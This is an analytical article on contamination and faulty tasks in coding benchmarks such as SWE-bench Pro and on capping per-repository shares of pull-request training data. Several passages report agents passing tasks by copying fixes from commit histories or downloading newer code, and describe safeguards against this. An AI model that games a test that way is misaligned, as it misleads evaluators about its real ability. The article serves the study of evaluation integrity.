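SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, relies on licences instead of dates to avoid contamination. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) argue that the GPL creates a legal barrier to using a project's code in commercial training data. They took 731 public tasks from 11 copyleft repositories and withheld another 858 from 12 similar ones. A third set of 276 tasks comes from 18 private start-up repositories.

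Scale Labs calls the licence a "legal deterrent", but it deters only developers who believe they need the licence. The Clean-PR paper, for example, describes no licence filter. Even a careful filter can miss copied files.

*AgentSeal*, an audit posted on Hugging Face's forum, looked for public copies of material from the 731 public tasks:

| What the audit looked for | Count |
|---|---:|
| Content that matches the audit's own index of public code | 12 tasks |
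| Source repositories that are probably in The Stack v2 | 76 |
| Gold patch text in some other repository | 234 tasks (32%) |
| Gold patch text in the project's default branch | about 75.4% |
| Hidden test code visible in the original pull request | 148 tasks (20.2%) |

The post states, "This audit does not prove model memorization." Public copies make contamination possible, but they don't show that any model trained on them. The 234 matches have no dates, so some copies may be newer than the models people are testing. Others may exist only because someone downloaded the benchmark to run it.

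Two of the other counts are puzzling. The 76 may be a number of tasks. It can't be a number of repositories, because the public tasks come from only 11. The check that produced it also uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes reports a match where there is none. The 148 looks low, given that Deng and colleagues took their tests from public commits. The audit shows that a licence hasn't stopped the answers from spreading, but it can't show how much any model learned from them.

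In February 2026 OpenAI searched SWE-bench Pro for contamination in the same way it had searched SWE-bench Verified, and found it "significantly rarer and less egregious". No model could reproduce a complete gold patch. The licences may have helped, but the gold patches in SWE-bench Pro also average 107 lines across four files, which would make them much harder to recite than Django's two-line username fix.

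More signs of memorisation appeared within months. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April, it put a warning about evidence of memorisation next to the model's SWE-bench Pro score. Anthropic reported that its own memorisation checks had flagged some of the benchmark's tasks for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Who still recommends SWE-bench Pro?

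OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, mainly because of faulty tasks rather than contamination. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the public tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. One, by AI agents with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. The other, by five software engineers per task, found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

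That top score is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many faults. According to the agents' review, about 30 of the 200 broken tasks had weak tests, which makes them easier to pass. The other 170 mostly had overly strict tests or misleading or incomplete descriptions, so a correct solution could fail. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 of those 170. It may have worked out the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered them.

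*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the whole public set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some tests require a class name that appears nowhere in the task, so a model can pass only if it guesses the name or has memorized it from training data.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company had found some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. Artificial Analysis switched to DeepSWE, a set of 113 expert-checked problems, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had adopted SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard before OpenAI's retraction, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes.

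SWE-bench Pro is now a poor choice as the main test of a new dataset. It could still be useful without the broken tasks, but Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody else can remove the same ones.

### Private and newly written tasks

Scrapers can't reach a company's private repositories, so private code is the best protected of the three. Models do much worse on the start-ups' private code in SWE-bench Pro than on its public tasks. In Deng and colleagues' 2025 results, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the private ones, and GPT-5 solved 41.8% and 15.7%.

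Contamination may not explain the whole gap. Commercial code may be harder, as Deng and colleagues suggest, and the test setup may also have changed. OpenAI gives 23.3% as the best public score at the start of its eight-month period, but the paper reports 42.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than the benchmark. The two figures almost certainly come from different setups, and it isn't clear which setup produced the private scores.

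Comparing a model's scores on the public tasks and the 858 withheld tasks would be fairer, because the two sets are similar and come from the same kind of project. A model that did much better on the public tasks would probably have trained on the benchmark itself. However, the withheld tasks still come from public repositories, so a model could have seen their fixes too.

Private code can also leak into training data. Start-ups now sell their repositories to AI companies, and a firm that has licensed its code for a benchmark might later sell it for training. Testing a model over the internet means sending the code to the company that runs the model, so the benchmark's owner has to trust that company not to train on the code. Deng and colleagues limited their detailed analysis to the public tasks to avoid leaking the private ones.

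Private tests are often small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of only ten tasks, built on production code licensed from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 38.8%. The 640 scored attempts work out to eight per task for each of eight configurations. Repeated attempts make the score on these tasks more precise, but ten tasks can't represent commercial programming in general.

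Outsiders also can't inspect a private test. Ganhotra gives the example of "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI published no results for competitors' models and didn't describe the benchmark's contents or how it was checked.

Commissioning new tasks on public projects is a good compromise. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had working engineers write 100 change requests for 87 open-source projects, each with its own reference solution. A model may have been trained on the project, but the solution has never been part of it. Pigott released 24 tasks for inspection and kept the other 76 private. Nearly half of the 100 come with control patches, such as valid alternatives and lazy shortcuts, that the grading software must score correctly. This guards against the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

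Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on these tasks and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Pigott chose the final tasks because they were hard for current models, so the scores are lower than they would be on a random selection of such work.

### Combining weak safeguards

*SWE-PRBench* combines several protections against contamination. It tests code review rather than repair, by checking whether a model finds the problems that human reviewers pointed out in 350 pull requests. The pull requests come from the six months before the benchmark's author, Deepak Kumar, fixed its contents. Kumar also took extra pull requests from GPL projects and penalised popular repositories, which are more likely to be in training data.

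The scoring barely penalizes popularity. Each repository gets a quality score out of 100 and needs 60 to qualify, and only 10 of the points depend on having few stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. A popular project can lose all 10 and still score 90. Another 40 points depend on recent and frequent pull requests, which popular projects tend to have.

Kumar also argues that some problems are safe from contamination because finding them requires tracing connections between files, so a memorised patch wouldn't help. But the answers in this benchmark are review comments, and some pull-request datasets include those. A model that had memorised the discussion could repeat the reviewer's point without tracing anything. In any case, only 43 of the 350 pull requests involve problems of this kind.

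The six-month period is the best of these safeguards, but it protects the benchmark only against models trained before the pull requests appeared. Kumar accepts that some risk remains and recommends that future tests use only pull requests merged after each model's training cut-off.

### When the environment contains the fix

The copying Artificial Analysis found can happen without contaminated training data. A task's environment usually contains the project's repository, set back to the base commit. Setting it back doesn't delete the later commits, so the fix may still be in the repository's history. An agent with internet access may also be able to download a newer version of the project.

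Test organisers can prevent this by removing the later history and blocking network access. SWE-rebench turns off web search for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. A third agent, Junie, had no such setting, so the team checked that its runs hadn't relied on web search beyond the task's own GitHub repository. That exception is significant because the repository is the most obvious place to find the fix.

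The same flaw can spoil training data. If an agent downloads the fix, its trajectory will pass the tests and survive a filter that keeps successful trajectories. A model trained to imitate that trajectory learns to look up the answer instead of repairing the code, and reinforcement learning would reward the same habit. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built 45,320 executable environments and selected about 13,000 trajectories for training. It dropped trajectories that contained `git pull`, the command that downloads a project's latest changes.

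Searching for one command catches only one way to reach the answer. It is safer to remove the later history and block the network before the agent starts.

### What to report

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". For a model trained on pull requests, the report should include at least the following:

1. **Training cut-off.** Give the latest date among the base model's data, the added pull requests and any model that supplied trajectories, since that model may pass on fixes it has memorised. If these end in June, December and September 2025, only tasks from January 2026 onwards count as new.
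2. **Blocked repositories.** List every excluded project and explain how the filter handled forks, copied files and former names.
3. **Score per repository.** Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If a new dataset adds 20 solved tasks and 18 of them are in Django, the model has probably learned more about Django than about programming.
4. **Score on newer tasks.** Test the model before and after the new training, and give the number of tasks. For a score near 50%, a margin of error of ±5 points takes about 384 tasks, or nearly seven months of SWE-rebench at February's rate.
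5. **Test environment.** State whether the agent had internet access or could see later commits.
6. **Result for every task.** If someone later finds that a task is broken or leaked, others can then remove it and recalculate the score without running the model again.

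## Measuring and capping the share of large projects

Almost half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, and training data can be just as lopsided. Dataset builders usually report how many repositories they used, but that count can hide the imbalance. Two other figures show it better, and limiting the number of pull requests taken from each repository can reduce it.

### Two measures of concentration

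If *n*ᵢ of a dataset's *N* pull requests come from repository *i*, that repository's share is *p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢ/*N*. The simplest measure of concentration is the combined share of the largest few repositories, such as the top three. It doesn't show how that total is divided among them. Three repositories that hold 70% between them might have 68%, 1% and 1%, or about 23% each.

The effective number of repositories takes every share into account:

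*N*eff = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …)

Economists call the sum in the denominator the Herfindahl index, and ecologists call it the Simpson index. *The emerging sectoral diversity of startup ecosystems* (2019), which applies it to investment in start-ups, describes the Simpson index as the probability that two randomly chosen individuals belong to the same species. For a training set, it is the probability that two pull requests drawn at random come from the same repository. If that probability is one in four, the effective number of repositories is four, meaning the dataset is as concentrated as one with four repositories of equal size.

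Many builders publish counts for only their largest repositories, or just the size of their cap. Even then, anyone can work out limits on the effective number:

- It is at most 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares that are known, because the missing repositories can only add to the sum.
- It is at least 1 divided by the largest share. Each *p*ᵢ² is no more than *p*ᵢ times the largest share, and the shares add up to 1.

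### SWE-bench Verified by repository

Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, give the number of SWE-bench Verified tasks from its three largest projects: 231 from Django, 75 from SymPy and 44 from Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation. Together they supply 350 of the 500 tasks, or 70%. These three counts already limit the effective number:

1 / (0.462² + 0.150² + 0.088²) = 4.1

So the benchmark's 12 repositories count as at most 4.1 equal ones. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark that adds machine-checked proofs to the same tasks, lists all 12:

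| Project | Tasks | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Django | 231 | 46.2% |
| SymPy | 75 | 15.0% |
| Sphinx | 44 | 8.8% |
| Matplotlib | 34 | 6.8% |
| scikit-learn | 32 | 6.4% |
| Astropy | 22 | 4.4% |
| xarray | 22 | 4.4% |
| pytest | 19 | 3.8% |
| Pylint | 10 | 2.0% |
| Requests | 8 | 1.6% |
| seaborn | 2 | 0.4% |
| Flask | 1 | 0.2% |

The squared shares add up to 0.2584, and 83% of that sum comes from Django. This gives an effective number of 3.9 projects. Without Django, the other 11 projects would have an effective number of 6.4, so dropping a repository can make a dataset more balanced.

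*SWE-Proof* also covers the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which are split almost evenly among three projects, with 96, 91 and 79 tasks. Their effective number of projects is 2.98. The effective number for SWE-bench Verified is only about one higher, even though its tasks come from 12 projects.

The effective number also shows how much a score could depend on the choice of projects. Suppose a model's true solve rate varies across projects with a standard deviation of σ. If the benchmark's projects are a sample of software in general, this variation adds a standard error of σ/√*N*eff to the overall score. With σ at 10 points, the added standard error is 5.1 points for SWE-bench Verified, but it would be 2.9 points if the 12 projects had equal numbers of tasks.

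Averaging the 12 projects' scores would end Django's dominance, but Flask's single task would then account for one-twelfth of the result.

### Many repositories, but a few supply most of the data

Training sets usually draw on far more repositories than benchmarks do, and their builders often cite the number as evidence of variety. In *SWE-Dev*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) started from 240,000 packages in Python's public index and ended with 38,000 training instances from 4,413 repositories. They say the dataset is significantly more diverse because more than 4,000 of those repositories have fewer than five instances each.

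The same numbers show that most of the data comes from less than a tenth of the repositories. If 4,001 repositories have at most four instances each, they supply no more than 16,004 in total. The other 412 must then supply at least about 22,000, which is 58% of the data and an average of 53 each. If there are more than 4,001 small repositories, the large ones are fewer and still supply more than half.

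This calculation depends on the count of 4,000 in the text. In their chart's caption, Wang and colleagues write only that "the majority" of repositories have fewer than five instances. That is consistent with the text, but if the majority were only a little over half, most of the data could come from a much larger group of repositories.

The effective number of repositories in SWE-Dev is at most about 1,170. It would reach that only if the 412 large repositories were equal in size, which is very unlikely in a collection this uneven.

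Other collections have the same shape:

- Russo describes a set of 33,596 agent-written pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. The 404 repositories with at least ten pull requests make up 14% of the repositories and supply 83% of the pull requests.
- In Savenkov's catalogue of private companies' code, the median repository has one pull request and the mean is 75.
- *daVinci-Dev* combines 4 million pull requests from the 10,000 most-starred repositories with 6 million from 740,000 Python repositories. The first group averages 400 per repository and the second about eight. Just over 1% of the repositories therefore supply at least 39% of the tokens.

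Zeng and colleagues also report a long tail, but one of their figures must be wrong. They write that more than 9,000 repositories contain fewer than three instances each, although their dataset comes from only 2,531 repositories. Publishing the number of instances from each repository would let readers catch this kind of error and calculate the effective number.

### Two ways to cap a repository

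A repository cap limits how much any one project can contribute. Clean-PR has the simpler version. If a repository has *n* pull requests left after the other filters, Zhu and colleagues keep

min(*n*, 2,000)

They choose the 2,000 at random and keep everything from smaller repositories.

For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues keep each pull request with a probability *r* that depends on the size of its repository:

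- *r*(*n*) = 0.8 − 0.7 × (*n* − 1)/999, for *n* from 1 to 1,000
- *r*(*n*) = 100/*n*, for *n* above 1,000

The probability falls in a straight line from 0.8 for a repository with one pull request to 0.1 for a repository with 1,000. Above that, it falls so that about 100 remain however large the repository is. The expected number kept is *n* × *r*(*n*):

| Pull requests in the repository | StarCoder2 probability | StarCoder2 expects to keep | Clean-PR keeps |
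|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 73 | 100 |
| 571 | 0.40 | 229 | 571 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 100 | 2,000 |

StarCoder2's rule keeps more pull requests from mid-sized projects than from the largest ones. The number kept per repository peaks at 229, for a repository with 571 pull requests, and then falls. A repository with 143 contributes about as many as one with 20,000, and every repository between 143 and 1,000 contributes more. If a project grew from 571 pull requests to 1,000 between two versions of the dataset, its contribution would shrink by more than half.

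Lozhkov and colleagues say only that they wanted more diversity, so the peak may be unintended. Multiplying a falling straight line by *n* gives a curve that rises and then falls. The rule also discards a fifth of repositories with a single pull request, which reduces variety a little. Clean-PR's rule has neither effect, but it lets the largest projects contribute 20 times as much.

A dataset with only three repositories, of 20,000, 571 and 100 pull requests, makes the difference clear:

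| | No cap | Clean-PR's cap | StarCoder2's rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pull requests kept | 20,671 | 2,671 | about 402 |
| Share of the 20,000-pull-request project | 97% | 75% | 25% |
| Largest share | 97% | 75% | 57% |
| Effective number | 1.07 | 1.65 | 2.4 |

Under StarCoder2's rule, the largest share belongs to the mid-sized project.

### What the caps removed

Clean-PR's cap of 2,000 pull requests per repository reduced the dataset from 2,585,778 pull requests to 2,015,708, a cut of 22%. The cap can have affected only a few repositories, since at most 1,007 of the 45,267 in the final dataset, or about 2%, can have reached the limit. Because no repository can supply more than 2,000 of the two million pull requests, Clean-PR's effective number is at least 1,008. The true value is probably well above that, but Zhu and colleagues don't publish the counts needed to calculate it.

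Applying StarCoder2's rule to the StarCoder2-style comparison data cut it from 6,037,781 pull requests to 2,112,688, a 65% reduction. The guaranteed effective number of repositories is much higher, at roughly 9,200, because the rule keeps at most about 229 pull requests from any one repository.

The tighter treatment of large projects explains only part of the gap between 22% and 65%. StarCoder2's rule keeps each pull request with a probability of at most 0.8, so it would remove at least 20% of any dataset, even one made up entirely of tiny repositories. The two rules also started from different pools, because Clean-PR had already dropped many pull requests that the StarCoder2-style filters kept, including those that change more than five core files.

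Both projects count a repository's pull requests after filtering, and this order also matters. Clean-PR's main filters keep 18.6% of raw pull requests, so taking 2,000 raw ones from each large project before filtering would have left an average of about 370. Projects with many bots would have lost the most, because automated version updates would have made up much of their 2,000.

A cap doesn't have to discard data permanently. Zhu and colleagues trained for two epochs, or passes through the dataset, and could have drawn a new random sample of 2,000 pull requests from each large repository for the second. A project with 20,000 pull requests would then have supplied nearly 4,000 different examples without increasing its share of the training.

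### Choosing the limit

Zhu and colleagues give no reason for choosing 2,000 in particular. A builder who has the count for each repository can try several limits and see what each one costs. The project counts in SWE-bench Verified are small enough to show the calculation:

| Limit per project | Tasks kept | Largest share | Effective number |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 500 | 46% | 3.9 |
| 75 | 344 | 22% | 7.0 |
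| 44 | 282 | 16% | 8.4 |
| 22 | 194 | 11% | 9.6 |

The first cut gives the largest gain per task removed. Limiting Django to 75 tasks, the same as SymPy, removes 31% of the data and raises the effective number by 3.1. Lowering the cap from 75 to 22 removes another 150 tasks and raises the effective number by only 2.6. A training set with a longer tail will give different numbers, but the same calculation works and takes seconds even for millions of pull requests.

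We can't tell from this table which limit is best for training, because a higher effective number isn't valuable in itself. The discarded pull requests may be good examples, and experiments are needed to find out whether losing them hurts the model.

### Counting pull requests or tokens

A cap on pull requests treats a one-line fix and a change to five long files as equal. During training, the model usually learns from each token, so a project with long files has more influence than its number of pull requests suggests. Clean-PR's averages differ a good deal between languages:

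| Language | Pull requests | Tokens | Tokens per pull request | Tokens in 2,000 pull requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C++ | 154,346 | 2.33 billion | 15,100 | 30 million |
| C | 56,812 | 0.76 billion | 13,400 | 27 million |
| Python | 389,881 | 3.83 billion | 9,800 | 20 million |
| JavaScript | 269,176 | 2.04 billion | 7,600 | 15 million |
| Ruby | 109,640 | 0.54 billion | 4,900 | 10 million |

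At these averages, a C++ project at the limit contributes three times as many tokens as a Ruby project at the limit. C++ makes up 7.7% of Clean-PR's pull requests but 13% of its tokens.

Large projects don't necessarily have longer pull requests. Clean-PR's cap removed about 4.3 billion tokens, or roughly 7,600 per discarded pull request, while the remaining pull requests average about 8,800. In this dataset, the largest projects therefore had a slightly smaller share of the tokens than of the pull requests.

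To limit each repository's influence directly, a dataset builder could give it a token budget and add randomly chosen pull requests until the budget runs out. The budget should count only the tokens the model has to predict, which in SWE-RL's format excludes the old files. However, a token budget leaves very few examples from projects with long files, and a single enormous pull request could use most of a repository's budget.

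*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of code review, sampled up to 100 human-written pull requests per repository and, for one comparison, up to 300 review comments per repository. The second limit keeps a project with very long discussions from dominating the comparison, even if it has no more pull requests than the others. A training set could limit pull requests and tokens per repository in the same way.

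Pull requests from one project often include the same files, which complicates any count of tokens. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (2026) measured repetition in the histories of 306 randomly sampled repositories and 25 mature ones, including all 12 behind SWE-bench. The median mature project was more repetitive than about 91% of the random sample. A million tokens from Django's history therefore probably contain less new text than a million tokens from many small projects. A builder could count each distinct passage once when calculating a project's share, but would have to compare the files as well as add up their lengths.

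### Sampling in proportion to a power of *n*

A fixed cap treats projects with 2,000 and 200,000 pull requests alike. A gentler rule keeps a number that grows with the size of the project, but more slowly:

kept = min(*n*, *c* × *n*^α)

Here *c* sets the overall size of the dataset, and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, every project keeps the same fraction of its pull requests, so the original imbalance remains. At α = 0, the rule becomes a fixed cap of *c* pull requests per project. Developers of multilingual models use similar formulas to stop English from crowding out languages with less text.

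With α = ½ and *c* = 10, the rule keeps every pull request from projects with up to 100. It keeps 239 from a project with 571, 316 from one with 1,000 and 1,414 from one with 20,000. Larger projects always contribute more than smaller ones, so the rule avoids StarCoder2's peak. Before sampling, a project with 20,000 pull requests has 200 times as many as one with 100. This rule reduces the ratio to 14, Clean-PR's cap reduces it to 20 and StarCoder2's rule reduces it to 1.4.

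The disadvantage is that there is no upper limit, so a project with a million pull requests would still contribute 10,000. Builders can add a fixed cap, but they then have to choose another number.

A sampler could also draw the same number of examples from every repository, but it would have to repeat the few pull requests from small projects many times. A model might then memorise them instead of learning from varied examples.

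### Random or recent pull requests

Once a project exceeds the cap, the builder has to decide which pull requests to keep. Clean-PR and StarCoder2 choose at random. If a project has produced 20,000 pull requests at a steady rate over ten years, a random sample of 2,000 includes about 200 from each year, while keeping the most recent 2,000 would cover only the last year.

Recent pull requests use current libraries and language features, but many more of them come from AI agents. They are also more likely to overlap with benchmarks built from new issues. They probably contain more repeated text too, because a project's files change less in one year than in ten.

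Selection by date can also happen by accident. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* collected its lists of pull requests with a program that stopped at 20,000 per repository, which for some large projects covered only the later part of the study period. The researchers completed the lists before starting the analysis, then compared their totals with GitHub's counts and found a shortfall of 0.30%. A builder who missed this gap would have only recent data from those large projects but data from the whole period for the others, and sampling at random from the lists wouldn't correct the imbalance.

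A builder can also deliberately spread the selection over time. To generate artificial tasks for Django, SymPy and Sphinx, Shen and colleagues took five equally spaced commits from each project, between its earliest and latest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The builder of a pull-request dataset could divide each project's history into years and take an equal number of pull requests from each, which would give quiet years more weight than a random draw does.

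Random selection is the better default because it preserves the project's mix of old and new work, large and small changes, and bug fixes and features. The builder should publish the random seed or the list of chosen pull requests so others can reproduce the selection.

### Forks and projects with the same owner

A cap works on whatever the builder counts as one repository. Suppose a project has 20,000 pull requests and five active forks with 500 each. Counting all six repositories separately weakens both caps:

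| | Clean-PR keeps | StarCoder2 expects to keep |
|---|---:|---:|
| Six separate repositories | 4,500 | about 1,230 |
| One group | 2,000 | 100 |

Forks undermine StarCoder2's rule far more, because each one is close to the size that the rule favours. Together, they contribute more than ten times as many pull requests as the original project.

*DRAGON* (2026), a system that classifies repositories by topic, removed 25,583 declared forks from its data and then other duplicates, keeping the most recently archived copy. That makes sense for classification, because two copies of a project have the same topic. But a fork that has developed separately for years has its own bugs and fixes, which a pull-request dataset would lose if the fork were deleted. A better approach is to group the fork with its parent, remove identical pull requests and apply the cap to the whole group.

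Grouping repositories by owner is harder to justify, because some owners are foundations that host hundreds of unrelated projects, and a single cap for all of them would discard a lot of variety. Without grouping, though, a company that keeps all its software in one repository gets at most 2,000 pull requests under Clean-PR's cap, while a company that splits the same code among 50 repositories could get 100,000. The 50 repositories probably share coding rules, test tools and reviewers, so the second company's habits would have far more influence on the model.

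A reasonable compromise is to limit the number of pull requests from each repository and set a higher limit for each owner. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) used two levels of limits for a different purpose. It grouped pull requests by code quality and size, then allowed each repository at most two per group and nine overall. The final sample had 465 pull requests from 246 repositories, only four of which reached the overall limit. Even with these tight limits, the effective number of repositories is only between 117 and 156, because 160 of the 246 supplied one pull request each.

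### Balancing more than the repository

Two projects can have equal shares and still contribute very similar work, such as small fixes to web applications. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to balance repositories, bug types and context lengths together. They built a training set of real bug fixes, which they reversed to teach a model how to introduce realistic bugs. The final set had 13,407 examples from 688 repositories, drawn from sources with more than 134,000 issues and fixes.

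They describe this as balancing the data as far as the available fixes allowed, but they give no formula, so another team couldn't reproduce the selection from the description alone. Logic errors and interface problems remained the most common types. Filtering and manual inspection also removed many examples, so the balancing accounts for only part of the reduction. Each property added to the balancing divides the data into smaller groups, and the rarest group limits how evenly a builder can balance the data. In the code-review study, low-quality code was so scarce among large merged pull requests that one group reached only 40 of its intended 56 examples, even after the sampler had gone through all 19,403 candidates.

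## What repository caps and variety change in the trained model

A repository cap makes a dataset more balanced, but it isn't clear whether this improves the coding model. No published study seems to have changed only the cap on pull requests and measured the result. Dataset builders have used caps for years without that evidence. *Repository-Level Prompt Generation for Large Language Models of Code* (2022) and *RepoFusion* (2023), two early projects on code completion, took at most 10,000 examples from any repository so that large ones wouldn't dominate training.

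The available evidence comes from experiments that changed something related, such as the number of repositories or the share of one project.

### Clean-PR and its baseline

The model that Zhu and colleagues trained on Clean-PR resolved 30.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and the one they trained on StarCoder2-style data resolved 20.4%. This comparison doesn't directly test the effect of a repository cap, because both datasets limit large repositories. The better model had the looser cap, since StarCoder2's rule lets the largest repositories contribute only a twentieth as much as Clean-PR's does.

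That doesn't make loose caps better, because the datasets also differ in edit format, file filtering and issue text. Zhu and colleagues' smaller experiments on Python data help show how much some of these differences matter. The table gives the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified and on the 300-task Lite version:

| Training data | Verified | Lite |
|---|---:|---:|
| StarCoder2-style, all languages | 20.4% | 15.7% |
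| Clean-PR, Python only, ordinary diffs, no linked issues (estimate) | 22.3% | 17.2% |
| Clean-PR, Python only, full recipe | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| Clean-PR, all languages | 30.6% | 24.3% |

The second row again depends on the assumption that the losses from using ordinary diffs and from leaving out linked issues can be added together. If so, edit format and issue text account for 5.5 of the 10.2 points on Verified, and the other languages account for 2.8.

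The remaining 1.9 points, or about ten tasks, are the combined effect of all the other differences between the first two rows, including the file filters, the caps, the mix of languages and the amount of data, which falls from 17.4 billion tokens to 3.8 billion. Some of these effects may cancel out, so the caps alone could have helped or hurt by more than 1.9 points.

Other measurements also suggest that much of the difference came from format. With Clean-PR, 95.2% of patches could be applied to the code, compared with 82.4% with the StarCoder2-style data. The gap was only three percentage points for finding the right file and about four for finding the right lines.

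Zhu and colleagues also added fine-tuning examples that included irrelevant files, which taught the model to leave those files alone. This raised the Clean-PR model from 27.4% to 30.6% with the same pull requests. That 3.2-point gain is larger than the 1.9 points that remain to be explained by the caps and everything else.

Outside SWE-bench, the model trained on Clean-PR also beat the one trained on StarCoder2-style data. It solved 12.3% of Multi-SWE-bench Flash, compared with 8.7%. On HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, its score rose to 59.8% during mid-training, while the other model's fell from 54.1% to 47.6%. Mid-training on Clean-PR also raised a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model from 14.2% to 20.4% on SWE-bench Verified. When the larger model worked as an agent instead of following a fixed sequence of steps, its score rose from 19.5% to 24.7%.

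All these results are for the whole recipe. In their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues credit the filtering, linked issues and verified edits, and don't mention the cap.

### More repositories, same amount of data

The most relevant experiments keep the amount of training data fixed and vary the number of repositories it comes from. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) created about 50,000 tasks by breaking working code in 128 Python projects, none from SWE-bench. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 700 trajectories from 4, 25, 50 or 100 of these projects.

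Performance on SWE-bench Verified rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories:

score ≈ *a* + *b* × log(number of repositories)

Under this formula, every doubling of the number of repositories adds the same number of points, so the first few dozen projects matter most. Going from 4 repositories to 25 would give 57% of the total gain, and each of the two doublings after that would give about 21%.

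The curve has only four points, so its exact shape is unreliable. The scores were probably also low. In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the same model trained on 507 trajectories with the same type of bug solved 8.6% of the tasks, with a reported uncertainty of 1.8 points. The difference between 50 and 100 repositories could easily be smaller than that uncertainty.

Three other projects found the same direction:

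- Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-Gym*, trained a model on 500 trajectories in which an agent had to find a function from a description and add a comment to it. Drawing one trajectory from each of 500 repositories worked better than drawing them all from seven large ones. They tested on only 50 easy SWE-bench tasks, so each task is worth two points.
- Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLI-Gym*, used 100 trajectories in which an agent repaired a broken computer system. Scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose each time they added repositories.
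- *POSEIDON* (2026) covers agents for scientific work. Its experiment also held the difficulty and mix of tasks constant while the share of available repositories rose from 20% to 100%. With 20%, the trained model did about as well as the untrained one on two benchmarks, or worse. With more repositories it eventually did clearly better.

Together these results make it likely that variety helps when the alternative is a handful of projects. They are weaker evidence about the effect of a cap on a corpus like Clean-PR, which has 45,267 repositories, because the experiments used at most 500. If the logarithmic pattern continued, going from 20,000 repositories to 40,000 would add as much as going from 50 to 100, but the gains may well level off before then.

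A cap makes repositories' shares of the dataset more equal without changing the number of repositories. This raises the effective number of repositories, but no experiment has shown that the effective number predicts a model's score as well as the plain count does.

Comparisons between whole datasets are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues used the same pipeline to collect trajectories and fine-tune a model on three sets of tasks:

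| Training tasks | Repositories | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---:|---:|
| SWE-Gym | 11 | 54.8% |
| SWE-smith | 128 | 54.6% |
| Scale-SWE | 5,200 | 64.0% |

Scale-SWE has the most repositories and the best score, but it also has the most tasks. SWE-smith has nearly 12 times as many repositories as SWE-Gym and did no better. SWE-smith's tasks are mostly artificial bugs, while SWE-Gym's come from real pull requests, so realistic problems may have made up for SWE-Gym's lack of variety.

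The variety of problems may also matter separately from the variety of code. *SWE-Mirror* (Wang, Zan and colleagues, 2025) took real issues from many projects and recreated them in other projects with similar functions, producing 60,671 tasks in only 40 repositories. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on some of these tasks gained 46 points on SWE-bench Verified. But nearly half of its 12,456 training trajectories came from SWE-rebench, which has thousands of repositories, so the result doesn't show that 40 repositories are enough.

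### What concentration gains

If a model will mostly work on one project, training on that project can help. Yang and colleagues tested this with SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library. They took a version of its code from just before January 2022, created bugs in it and collected 700 trajectories. They evaluated on 22 later tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so the training code couldn't contain the fixes.

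| Model | Without SymPy training | With SymPy training | Difference in tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 billion parameters | 13.6% | 21.2% | 1.7 |
| 32 billion parameters | 33.3% | 42.4% | 2.0 |

The scores include fractions of a task, which suggests that they are averages over several runs. A difference of two tasks out of 22 could easily be chance. The comparison for the smaller model is at least fair, because the model it was compared with trained on 700 trajectories from 100 other repositories. The larger specialist trained on the 700 SymPy trajectories in addition to the general training that both models received, so some of its improvement may come from longer training. Yang and colleagues report only slight losses on the whole benchmark.

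Shen and colleagues have much better evidence for Django, with 231 tasks and three runs of each test. They had a teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, improve a randomly chosen function, describe the change as if in a pull request, and then try to reproduce it from that description alone. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 of the resulting trajectories.

The Django specialist solved 52.23% of the Django tasks, compared with 51.20% for its teacher. That is a difference of about two tasks, well within the variation between runs. The comparison with general training is more useful:

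| Training data | Django | SymPy |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8,000 trajectories from the tested project | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| The tested project, without filtering | 49.9% | 46.7% |
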